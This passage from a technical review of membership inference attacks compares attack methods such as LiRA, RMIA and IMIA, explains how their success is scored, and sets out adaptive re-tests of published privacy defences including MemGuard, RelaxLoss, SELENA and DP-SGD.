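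A tester with a small budget therefore has good reason to choose RMIA, but should not treat the result as the worst case. In Pollock and colleagues' comparison, RMIA with two models found about a quarter as many members as LiRA with 256. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* describes LiRA as the strongest attack when more than 128 shadow models are available. The table suggests that LiRA's advantage can begin earlier, between 16 and 64 models.

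### Newer attacks

Several attacks published since 2025 have outperformed both LiRA and RMIA in their designers' tests. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed one for online use and one for offline use. (They call these settings "adaptive" and "non-adaptive", but the difference concerns when the attacker trains the shadow models and has nothing to do with adapting to a defence.)

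The online method, CMIA, uses what the attacker learns about one record to judge others. For example, if a near-duplicate of a photograph was in the training data, that may explain the target model's confidence in the photograph. The attacker runs LiRA or a similar attack, assumes the most certain answers are correct, trains new shadow models consistent with them and repeats the process. On CIFAR-10, this raised LiRA's TPR from 8.5% to 9.7% at an FPR of 0.1%. Each round trains as many shadow models as the original attack, so CMIA used more compute than LiRA alone. The extra models alone probably do not explain the gain, however, since Carlini and colleagues' LiRA found 8.4% of members with either 256 or 1,024 shadow models.

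The offline method, PMIA, has no models trained on the candidate, so it estimates how they would behave from shadow models' behaviour on their own training records, such as those of the same class. At a false positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, PMIA found 3.3% of members, RMIA 2.6% and offline LiRA 0.8%.

*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMIA, which reduces computation by training ten shadow models to reproduce the target's confidence scores. It then trains them further on selected records to learn how such a model responds to its members. In the online setting on CIFAR-10, IMIA found 3.6% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 2.6% for LiRA with 256 models. IMIA took 7 hours on one A100 graphics processor and LiRA took 142.

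IMIA saves computing but needs more queries. To test one person's record, LiRA queries the target only about that record and perhaps some altered copies. IMIA also has to query the target about all the data used to train the imitators. A strict limit on queries could therefore stop IMIA without affecting LiRA.

The designers of these attacks ran the comparisons themselves, and such results do not always hold in other tests. Galichin and colleagues (2025) train LiRA's shadow models by distilling the target, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that they reported improvements over LiRA. When Du and colleagues tested that attack offline, it found 3.9% of members on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.7% for LiRA, but on CIFAR-10 both found about 0.9%.

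Results from different papers are also hard to compare. At an FPR of 0.001% on CIFAR-100, online LiRA found 11.2% of members in Carlini and colleagues' tests, 23.2% in the paper on CMIA and PMIA, and 5.4% in the paper on IMIA, although its average accuracy was between 81% and 83% in all three. The models and data splits differed, and at such a low FPR one or two non-members can change the result. To find out whether a new attack is stronger than an existing one, a tester has to run both on the same target.

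When a new attack is compared with an older one, the older attack also has to run at full strength. Du and colleagues observe that many researchers compare their attacks with LiRA using only 64 or 128 shadow models, because using 256 takes too much compute. Going by the results in Pollock and colleagues' table, a new attack that found 8% of members would beat LiRA with 64 shadow models but lose to LiRA with 256.

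Researchers still use large numbers of models. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) introduces another attack that compares pairs of records, and tests it with 254 reference models.

### What "state of the art" depends on

LiRA, RMIA, Attack R and the newer attacks all need confidence scores, so an attacker who sees only the predicted class must use other methods. An attacker who can read the target's parameters has further options, such as the attack in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, which replaces the reference models with a probability distribution over those parameters.

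LiRA's reputation also rests mainly on its online form. Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline form was only slightly weaker, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues could not reproduce those offline results, even with the original code. In the paper by Du and colleagues that introduced CMIA and PMIA, LiRA found 8.5% of CIFAR-10 members online and 0.8% offline at an FPR of 0.1%, though the two tests used different data splits. If the threat model rules out training on the candidates, offline LiRA alone is a poor choice for the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10 at the same FPR, RMIA and PMIA beat it offline in that paper's tests, and IMIA did so in the tests of the paper that introduced IMIA.

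An attacker who cannot train any reference models may still do better than by applying one loss threshold to every record. Bertran and colleagues (2023) train a separate model to predict a suitable threshold for each record. In Zarifzadeh and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, this method had an AUC of 70.8%, compared with 67.6% for online LiRA with two reference models and 72.2% for RMIA with one. Tuning Bertran and colleagues' method does involve training several models, though.

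The ranking of attacks depends on the metric. In the IMIA paper's offline tests, the plain loss attack had an average accuracy of 75.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 67.4% for LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 2.7% of members and the loss attack found none.

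## How the success of a membership attack is scored

The scores used to rank membership attacks are all calculated from the same results, but they differ in where they set the threshold for guessing "member" and in whose results they average.

### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, usually on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members. It depends on the threshold, the score above which the attacker guesses "member". Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under this curve.

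In the paper that introduced LiRA, Carlini and colleagues objected that accuracy gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives. An attacker who wants to expose people can tolerate missing members, but not labelling non-members as members. Accuracy also doesn't show how success is distributed. Suppose one attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Only the first can expose anyone, yet both have an accuracy of 50.05%.

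The AUC has the same weakness, since the first of these attacks would score barely above 0.5. More than half of any normal AUC also comes from thresholds that would be useless in practice, because the attacker wrongly flags over half of the non-members. On Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss attack did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%, even though its accuracy was about 60%.

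They therefore recommended fixing a low FPR, such as 0.1%, and reporting the TPR there, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that the low rates are visible. Most researchers now do this. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks that had similar AUCs, but at an FPR of 0.01% one found 2.76% of members and the other found 0.11%. But any single low FPR is an arbitrary choice, and a test with 1,000 non-members allows only one false positive at 0.1%. *LeakBoost* (2026) adds a partial AUC, which covers only the low-FPR part of the curve and so depends less on any one point.

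### One exposed person

The TPR at a low FPR is still an average over everyone in the training data. Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It picks one record in advance, then publishes a 1 if that record was in the training data and a 0 if it was not. It reveals nothing about anyone else. Any attack on it satisfies

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|,

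where |D| is the number of records tested, members and non-members together, and both rates are averages over random choices of the training data. The attacker is certain about one record and has to guess about the rest. With 50,000 records, the attack beats guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points. Doubling the number of records would halve even that, but the attacker would still be certain about the same person.

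Aerni and colleagues found a similar gap in ordinary models. They started with 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used 64 of these as LiRA's shadow models to attack the other 19,936, and scored the results in two ways.

The population score was calculated for one target model at a time, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the model's non-members. On average, the attack identified 4% of members. The individual score was calculated for one image at a time, using a threshold that wrongly flagged the image in 0.1% of the models trained without it. For the most exposed image, the attack detected membership in 99.9% of the models trained with it. About 10,000 models were trained without that image, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to about ten false alarms, enough for a fairly reliable estimate. The most exposed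 images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, found the same pattern in seven medical datasets, including X-rays, electrocardiograms and health records. They trained only 200 models for each dataset and calculated an AUC for each record from normal curves:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

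Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the record's scores from models trained with the record ("in") or without it ("out"). If the mean is 4 for "in" and 1 for "out", and both standard deviations are 1, the AUC is 0.98. Each patient with several records received the highest of those records' scores, because recognising one record is enough to reveal that the patient's data were used.

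Measured across all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but a few patients had AUCs close to 1. In a dermatology dataset, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest model to about one in ten with a large pre-trained one. Some groups were also more exposed than others. In emergency department records, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset.

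The AUC is more useful for comparing individuals than for summarising a population. Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 or more "near-perfect" success, which is too strong if the attacker can tolerate only a few false alarms. If the attack's scores for members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a true-positive rate of only about 22% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

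### Canaries

A tester needs well over 1,000 results for non-members to measure a TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The tester can get them from many records in one model, which gives a population average, or from one record in thousands of models, which takes more compute than most testers have. Aerni and colleagues compromise by using a few hundred canaries and a few dozen models.

They gave 500 images random wrong labels to use as canaries and trained 64 models, each on a dataset that included about half of the canaries. Each model was the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gave 32,000 guesses, about half of them on non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allowed about 16 false positives. The resulting ROC curve closely matched that of the most exposed real image, which had taken 20,000 models to measure.

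The measured TPR depends heavily on the choice of canaries. It would again be about 4% with 500 random images, and it was only 63% with the 500 most exposed real images, because exposure falls quickly after the first few. Mislabelled images work better because each one is highly exposed and a model cannot learn one random label from the others. If the canaries were 500 boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would stand out less. Some defences require other kinds of canary.

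The same attack can give very different results on canaries and on ordinary records. Aerni and colleagues tested RelaxLoss, a defence that limits overfitting by keeping the training loss above a set level. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 2.2% of randomly chosen members and 74.1% of the canaries, which were mislabelled members. The researchers used LiRA without adapting it to RelaxLoss in both cases, so the difference comes from the records alone.

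Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that real records may be more or less exposed than the canaries that stand in for them. CIFAR-10 contains mislabelled images, and results from the 20,000 models confirmed that the canaries resembled the worst of them. A hospital would need its own reasons to believe that its data contain patients as unusual as its canaries. It could also look for exposed patients directly. The method in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) estimates, without training more models, how much a model's loss on a record would rise if the record were left out of training.

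### How far to trust an accusation

A TPR does not tell an attacker how likely a flagged person is to be a member. That probability is the precision, and it depends on how common members are among the candidates. If a share π of the candidates are members, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The table applies this to 100,000 candidates, using the population result above, a TPR of 4% at an FPR of 0.1%.

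| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 50 | 98% |
| 10% | 400 | 90 | 82% |
| 1% | 40 | 99 | 29% |

Carlini and colleagues preferred the TPR and FPR because they do not depend on the share of members, which is often unknown. This makes them better for comparing attacks. But someone who acts on an accusation needs the precision, which depends on the prior probability of membership. The right prior depends on what the attacker already knows. An insurer who knows that someone was treated at the hospital that built the model might start from 50%, but from far below 1% when checking everyone in the city. Testers can report the precision for several priors without running more attacks.

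### The 2026 re-test of LiRA

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, who wrote the critical review of membership inference discussed earlier, re-tested LiRA with Khalil in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They kept the attacker strong, with 256 models and data from the target's distribution. They tested targets trained to avoid overfitting, as well as the shadow-model thresholds and rare members already described.

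The baseline followed the original LiRA tests. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was only about six percentage points lower on test data than on training data, but its test loss was 71 times its training loss. The model was far more confident about images it had seen. More varied image alterations, dropout and stronger weight decay cut the loss ratio to 1.9. Starting from a model pre-trained on ImageNet cut it to 1.4. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for online LiRA at an intended FPR of 0.1%.

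| Training | Test accuracy | TPR | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 10.2% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.8% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Against overfitting, pre-trained | 97.0% | 0.6% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

On CIFAR-10, better training made the model more accurate and harder to attack. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of shopping records, the measures against overfitting lowered accuracy by between one and two points when used without pre-training.

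The table somewhat overstates the protection because it uses the version of LiRA that estimates a separate spread for each record. A version with one spread for all records did better on the harder targets, with a TPR of 3.5% instead of 2.8% and, after pre-training, 0.8% instead of 0.6%. If we compare the best version in each case, LiRA's success fell by factors of about 3 and 12, not 4 and 18.

Most of the loss of precision in the table comes from the training, not the thresholds. By the formula above, an attacker who tuned the threshold on the target would have had a precision of about 75% in the second row, at 10% members, instead of 72.8%. Thresholds mattered much more at an intended FPR of 0.001%. With about 25,000 non-members, that rate corresponds to 0.25 false alarms, so a threshold tuned on the target allows none and the measured precision is automatically 100%. With thresholds from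 shadow models, precision on the models trained to limit overfitting averaged 90.9% when 10% of candidates were members and 66.5% when 1% were. The 66.5% average had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across targets, because a single false alarm already meant an FPR of 0.004%.

The re-test also repeated the whole experiment twelve times on CIFAR-10, with identical settings but different random seeds, to check whether LiRA flags the same images each time. Each run had 256 models, and an image counted as flagged if the attack correctly identified it in at least one of them. At an FPR of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 (7.6%) in all twelve. Under a stricter rule, an image had to be identified in at least 64 of the 128 models trained on it, with no false alarms in the other 128. That rule flagged 401 images in at least one run and none in all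 twelve.

LiRA's ranking of the images was more stable. On average, 330 of the 500 most exposed images in one run were also in the top 500 in another, and most of the others fell only slightly below the cut-off. An owner who wants to protect the most exposed people should therefore take a generous list from the ranking, preferably from several runs, instead of only those who cross a strict threshold in a single run.

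This is good evidence that earlier tests overstated how many people LiRA can expose in a well-trained model. It is weaker evidence that such a model protects everyone, because the TPRs in the table are population averages, and RelaxLoss also looked safe by that measure. Knolle and colleagues took explicit steps to prevent overfitting in their medical models and still found highly exposed patients.

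### Which training sets to average over

Tests of LiRA usually draw every model's training data from one fixed dataset. If each model uses half of it, any two training sets share many records, and the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. Jälkö and colleagues show that this makes the attack look stronger than it is. For a training set of *N* records drawn from a pool of *N*₊, the variance of a record's scores shrinks by a factor of roughly

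1 − *N*/*N*₊.

When each model uses half the pool, the variance is about half what it should be, so the curves for members and non-members are narrower and easier to tell apart. By the AUC formula above, a record with a true AUC of 0.70 would appear to have an AUC of about 0.77.

In experiments on census records and medical images, the overestimate grew as each model used a larger share of the pool. Dividing the variance by the factor largely corrected the overestimate for the medical images, but overcorrected it for the census records when the share was large. Some variation comes from randomness in training, and a larger pool would not change it. Jälkö and colleagues separate the two sources by repeating the experiment with different shares, which requires training more models.

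They also found that applying one threshold to all records' scores overstates the average individual TPR, because the false-alarm rate then varies between them. Measuring each score in standard deviations from that record's non-member average removed most of the error and required no further training.

Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lost in the Averages* for varying the training data less. A record that stands out in one dataset may be ordinary in another, so averaging over many datasets can hide the risk that the released model poses to that record. They trained half of their models on the actual dataset and half on a copy with the target record replaced. The models otherwise differed only in their random seed.

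They counted a record as high-risk if its AUC exceeded 0.8. For a program that generates synthetic census records, the usual test missed 94% of the records their method classed as high-risk. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it missed 40%. The cut-off makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because the typical difference in AUC was only 0.07 in both cases and many records may have only just crossed it. For some of the census records, though, the difference was as large as 0.26.

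Someone comparing training methods for future use wants to know how the methods would behave on fresh data, and so should apply Jälkö and colleagues' correction. An owner about to release a model already has the dataset and should keep it fixed, as Guépin and colleagues do.

### Matching the score to the question

To test whether a model exposes any one person, the tester needs individual scores, or canaries where individual scores take too much computation. The European Data Protection Board's test requires the risk to be insignificant for every individual, which a population average cannot show. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) nevertheless links the usual population measure, the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, to the "reasonably likely" standard in European data protection law.

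The population TPR at low FPR estimates the share of people an attack would expose. A TPR of 4% on a model trained on a million people means about 40,000 identified members. This metric is also practical for comparing attacks, because one target model can supply thousands of results.

Precision is the relevant score for deciding whether to believe an accusation, provided that the prior is stated and the attacker could have set the threshold. Precision can also differ greatly between people. When 1% of candidates are members, the population rates above give a precision of 29%. With the same prior, the precision is 91% for the most exposed CIFAR-10 image, which has its own threshold and a TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1%.

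## Adapting membership attacks to the defence under test

People who design a defence against membership inference usually test it themselves, and they often report that attacks do no better than guessing. Other researchers have later found much more leakage in the same defences by choosing attacks and target records to suit how each defence works.

### Defences that hide confidence

MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes the confidence scores a trained model returns but not the model itself. The service runs its own attack classifier, which estimates from the scores how likely a record is to be a member of the training set. The service then looks for the smallest change to the scores that brings this estimate to exactly 0.5 without changing the predicted class, so the model loses no accuracy.

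Adversarial regularisation (Nasr et al., 2018) changes the training instead. At each step, an attack classifier learns to distinguish the model's outputs on training data from its outputs on other data. The model then learns to predict well while misleading that classifier.

Both teams tested their defences against neural-network attacks. Song and Mittal re-tested them with simpler attacks in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*. These attacks compare a single number, such as the confidence in the correct class, with a threshold for each class. The datasets are shopping records (Purchase100), hospital discharges (Texas100) and location check-ins (Location30). Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

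| Defence | Dataset | Attack accuracy in the designers' test | In the re-test | Best attack with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Purchase100 | 51.6% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Adversarial regularisation | Texas100 | 51.0% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| MemGuard | Location30 | 50.1% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| MemGuard | Texas100 | 50.3% | 74.2% | 79.4% |

The defences did reduce leakage, but by much less than their designers had reported. With MemGuard, the attacker hardly needed the confidence scores. Guessing "member" whenever the predicted class is right has an expected accuracy of

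1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

The Texas100 model was right on 99.95% of its training records and 51.77% of its test records, which gives an attack accuracy of about 74%, as in the re-test. MemGuard never changes the predicted class, so it cannot affect this attack. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call it the gap attack and recommend it as a warning sign. If an attack on the confidence scores does clearly worse than the gap attack, the defence is probably confidence masking, their term for hiding the evidence of membership without removing it. MemGuard's designers reported an attack accuracy of 50.3%, about 24 points below the gap attack, so this simple comparison would have exposed the problem.

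MemGuard's designers tested it against six attack classifiers, two of which took some account of the defence. One rounded the scores to one decimal place, and the other learned to tolerate noise. But neither attacker knew exactly how the service generated the noise. Song and Mittal argue that the attacker should train shadow models with the defence in place and fit the attack to those models' outputs.

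They also compared adversarial regularisation with stopping training early. The defence lowered test accuracy on Purchase100 from 80.9% to 76.6%. An undefended model whose training was stopped at 76.4% test accuracy was no easier to attack, with an attack accuracy of 59.2%. On Texas100, the early-stopped model was 1.5 points more accurate than the defended one, and attack accuracy was only about one point higher.

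### Attacks that need only the predicted class

Choquette-Choo and colleagues built attacks that do better than the gap attack without using confidence scores. Slight changes to a training record tend not to change the model's prediction. The attacker therefore submits altered copies of a record, such as shifted or rotated images or records with random noise added, and counts how often the predicted class changes. A version that needs more queries measures the record's distance from the decision boundary by searching for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction.

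For logistic regression, this distance gives the same information as the confidence, because the confidence rises with the weighted sum **w**·**x** + β and the distance is that sum divided by ‖**w**‖. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected roughly the same for neural networks, and their results support this. On Texas100, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of an attack on the confidence scores from 84.0% to 50.0%, while the attack with random noise stayed at 80.3%. On Purchase100, the confidence attack fell from 86.1% to 50.0% and the noise attack stayed at 87.4%. The target models overfitted heavily, so all the attacks were unusually accurate, but this does not affect the comparison with and without MemGuard.

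The noise attack used 10,000 queries per record in these tests. On CIFAR-10, the boundary search matched the best confidence attack with about 2,500 queries, which would have cost about $0.25 per record at one commercial service's prices. Even with fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks beat the gap attack by four points. A query limit would weaken these attacks, but an attacker could get around it by opening several accounts.

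Other teams reached the same conclusion independently. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) found that altering the confidence scores does not stop label-only attacks. In *Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference* (2021), Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz count how often the model assigns each class to altered copies of a record, then run an ordinary attack using the counts as confidence scores.

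Attackers can also exploit data augmentation, a common training technique. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on shifted copies of each image, which raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the attack that uses confidence scores. But an attacker who queried the same shifted copies did better than before, because the model had learned those copies too.

### Five defences re-tested

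Aerni and colleagues chose four published defences and one training method that people assume to be private. They left out several well-known defences, including MemGuard and adversarial regularisation, that others had already broken. They tuned any available privacy settings for the most privacy possible while keeping test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88% or higher. They then asked where each defence might reveal membership and which records it would protect least.

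The table compares plain LiRA on randomly chosen records with the attack and canaries selected for each defence. The tests of self-supervised learning used two methods, SimCLR and MoCo. All leakage figures are TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Defence | Attack selected | Canaries | LiRA, random records | Selected attack, canaries | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Label-only | Mislabelled images | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
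| RelaxLoss | LiRA | Mislabelled images | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | LiRA | Mislabelled images with duplicates | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Data-free distillation | LiRA | Mislabelled images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | LiRA on the encoder | ImageNet images | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | LiRA on the encoder | ImageNet images | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |

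An undefended model leaked 13.4% on random records and 100% on canaries, with an accuracy of 94.1%.

The set-up gave the attacker an unusual advantage, because the shadow models shared 49,500 training images with the target and differed only in the 500 records under test. Aerni and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of redrawing all the data and found that the shared images did not inflate the measured leakage.

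**HAMP** trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that preserve only the order of the classes. LiRA uses the model's confidence in the correct class to infer membership, and the random scores hide that confidence. Aerni and colleagues therefore queried 18 flipped and shifted versions of each image and recorded which ones the model classified correctly. They then fitted a logistic regression on the shadow models to turn the 18 results into a membership score.

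On random records, this attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA. Switching to mislabelled canaries raised the TPR about fivefold again, to 28.5%. The true leakage may be higher still. When Aerni and colleagues turned off the disguise and ran LiRA on the canaries, it found more than twice as many members as the label-only attack had. They suspect that more resource-intensive label-only attacks could close the gap, but they did not try searching for the decision boundary, which *OSLO* (2024) describes as the state of the art in label-only attacks.

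RelaxLoss sets a minimum for the average loss of each training batch. When the average falls below this minimum, training takes a step that raises it again, but the model can still memorise a single unusual record. LiRA needed no adaptation here, because RelaxLoss does not disguise the confidence scores.

**Data-free distillation** first trains a teacher model on the private data. A generator then produces synthetic images that fit statistics stored in the teacher, and a student model is trained on the teacher's outputs for those images. The owner releases only the student, which was never trained on a real record. Aerni and colleagues knew of no earlier membership inference test of this method. Some researchers had argued that the method was private because the synthetic images did not look like the training images.

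Distillation on synthetic images leaked the least of the five defences on random records. On mislabelled canaries, however, plain LiRA reached 72.2% against it, a result exceeded only against RelaxLoss. The student model leaked which mislabelled images its teacher had seen, even though the synthetic data did not include those labels. Aerni and colleagues left the explanation to future work. They also tried to exploit the synthetic images directly but found no attack stronger than LiRA.

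**SELENA** divides the training data into overlapping parts (25 in this test) and trains a separate teacher on each. A student then learns from the teachers' answers to every training record, using only teachers that did not train on that record. SELENA's designers proved that querying this ensemble about a record reveals nothing about whether that record was a member.

The proof does not cover what the ensemble's answer for one record reveals about another. Suppose the data contain two nearly identical photographs of a cat, one of them labelled "dog". When the student trains on the correctly labelled photograph, some of the teachers it consults will have trained on the other one and will answer "dog". The student then receives the wrong label, which is evidence that the mislabelled photograph was in the data.

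Mislabelled canaries alone gave a TPR of 13.8%. Aerni and colleagues then made 250 pairs of identical images, mislabelled one image in each pair and attacked only the mislabelled ones. The TPR rose to 52.7%. The attack depends on the correctly labelled duplicate, which was in the training data only half the time, so the TPR could hardly have gone much higher. When the duplicates were always present, LiRA found 99.7% of the mislabelled images, although this setup resembles an attacker planting data.

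CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates with different labels, such as a picture of a hairless cat that closely resembles one of a small dog, although SELENA's designers considered such records unlikely in practice. A hospital that holds several scans of each patient could easily have one labelled with the wrong diagnosis.

**Self-supervised learning** trains most of the model without labels. An encoder learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, and a simple classifier then learns to predict labels from those representations. LiRA uses the classifier's confidence as its score, but most of the memorisation is likely to happen in the encoder. Aerni and colleagues replaced that score with the similarity between the representations of two altered versions of an image, which they expected to be higher for members.

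They also needed different canaries, because the encoder is trained without labels and so a wrong label does not make an image stand out. The finished models gave mislabelled canaries their assigned label only 1.3% of the time. Instead, they used 500 ImageNet images, each from a different class, that look unlike anything in CIFAR-10.

On random records, plain LiRA found 2.0% of members for the encoder trained with MoCo. The new score found 3.6% when the attacker saw only the classifier's outputs and 23.6% when the attacker could read the encoder's outputs. Most of the increase therefore came from giving the attacker more access. With the ImageNet canaries, the attack that reads the encoder's outputs reached 65.0%. That figure is a fair measure for an owner who publishes the encoder, but the results for the classifier's outputs are more appropriate for an owner who only answers queries.

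### What to compare a defence with

Even a leaky defence may be worth using if nothing else protects as well at the same accuracy. Researchers usually compare a new defence with DP-SGD, but often choose a version too inaccurate to use. In the original evaluations of these five defences, no DP-SGD model exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers used an early form of DP-SGD and added enough noise for a moderately strong privacy guarantee, although their own defences offered no guarantee.

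Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, giving up its privacy guarantee. They used newer techniques, such as averaging each image's gradient over eight altered copies before clipping it. They attacked the resulting models with LiRA and three types of canary, and reported the highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| DP-SGD version | Test accuracy | ε | TPR on canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium accuracy | 88.3% | about 3,558 | 2.7% |
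| High accuracy | 91.1% | about 180 million | 9.5% |
| Very high accuracy | 91.8% | about 1.1 billion | 63.2% |

With values of ε this large, the guarantee does not rule out an attack that identifies every member with almost no false alarms. Even so, the first two versions had low measured leakage. HAMP leaked about ten times as much as the medium version at almost the same accuracy. Compared with the high-accuracy version, SELENA leaked 5.5 times as much and data-free distillation 7.6 times as much.

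However, SELENA and data-free distillation are slightly more accurate than the 91.1% version of DP-SGD, and raising DP-SGD's accuracy by 0.7 points increased its leakage from 9.5% to 63.2%. Data-free distillation leaked 72.2% at almost exactly the same accuracy as this second DP-SGD model, while SELENA was more accurate than that model and leaked less. The evidence for DP-SGD as a practical defence is therefore strong up to about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and weak above it. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no defence can protect the most exposed records at the highest accuracies, because a model may have to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

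DP-SGD may also have had an easier test. Aerni and colleagues knew of no adaptive attack on it that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model. Chen and colleagues found that LiRA performed close to guessing on a model trained with DP-SGD, and they attribute this to LiRA adapting poorly to the noise. But RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation were also tested with plain LiRA, and all three leaked far more than the first two DP-SGD versions.

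Standard measures against overfitting would make a useful second baseline. They greatly reduced LiRA's success in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, although that result is for ordinary records, not canaries.

### Limits of the re-test

Aerni and colleagues used only CIFAR-10. One dataset is enough to refute the claim that a defence protects everyone, but it does not show how much the same defence would leak on medical records. Aerni and colleagues do not claim that their attacks are optimal, so the ranking of the five defences could change if someone found a better attack on one of them.

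Aerni and colleagues relied on judgement to design their canaries, studying how each defence works and trying out ideas, and they describe finding a systematic method as an open problem. Research on canary design continues, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries for audits that train only one model.

### Defences published since

Several later studies use this kind of test. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* tests its attack on undefended models, RelaxLoss and DP-SGD, with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models for each. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) uses 600 to 1,500 mislabelled canaries to test training spread over many computers, and finds TPRs of up to 100% at an FPR of 1%. Neither proposes a defence of the kind tested here. Of four defences published in 2025 and 2026, one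 has an evaluation that comes close to following the protocol.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that runs after each pass through the data. It discards the few records in each class that produce the largest gradients, up to about 10% of the training set in total. Modi and colleagues prove that adding this filter to DP-SGD leaves its guarantee unchanged. They also reproduced the 28.5% result against HAMP, then ran the same attack on models trained with the filter but without DP-SGD's noise. With 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models, the attack identified 0.95% of members at an FPR of 0.1%.

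This figure is weaker evidence for the filter than it appears. Aerni and colleagues designed the label-only attack for a defence that disguises confidence scores. The filter leaves the scores intact, so LiRA would be a more natural choice. The filter is also most likely to discard mislabelled images, because they tend to produce large gradients, so a test adapted to it needs canaries that the filter keeps.

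Modi and colleagues looked for such canaries. They repeatedly adjusted an image to keep its gradient below the filter's cut-off, but the filter still discarded it, on average no later than the 17th of 100 passes. Even without the filter, the adjusted image was harder to tell apart from non-members than the original, so the search had not produced a strong canary. They broke the defence only by letting the attacker choose gradients directly, which their threat model rules out. In that attack, they planted two groups of canaries whose gradients cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, raising the measured lower bound on ε for the whole group from 4.43 to 27.26.

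Their comparison with DP-SGD also differs from the protocol. They use the same ε with and without the filter, which suits their aim of keeping the guarantee, but their CIFAR-10 models reached about 71% accuracy at best. The results do not show how the filter would compare with DP-SGD tuned for 91% accuracy.

Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, add noise to a model's outputs, varying the amount with the model's uncertainty about each query. They test against LiRA, but their threat model excludes attacks that use only the predicted class. This is hard to justify, because anyone who receives the confidence scores can also see which class scores highest. They also assume that attackers rarely repeat a query. If the noise is fresh each time, averaging 100 answers to the same query would reduce it to a tenth. They acknowledge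 this problem and suggest that the service could store its answers and return the same one each time. All five defences they compare against are heuristic.

The other two defences each target a particular type of attack. *FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, 2026) protects language models that several organisations fine-tune together by sharing gradients instead of data. The ProjRes attack checks how well a candidate record fits the directions in those gradients. FISGuard fixes these directions in advance using public data, which lowers the AUC of ProjRes to about 0.5 in most settings. This is good evidence that FISGuard works against the original ProjRes, but an attacker who knew about the defence would look for signs of membership in the gradients that the organisations still share. *TIER* (2026) targets attacks that choose which parts of an input to alter using attribution maps, which show how much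 each part influenced the prediction.

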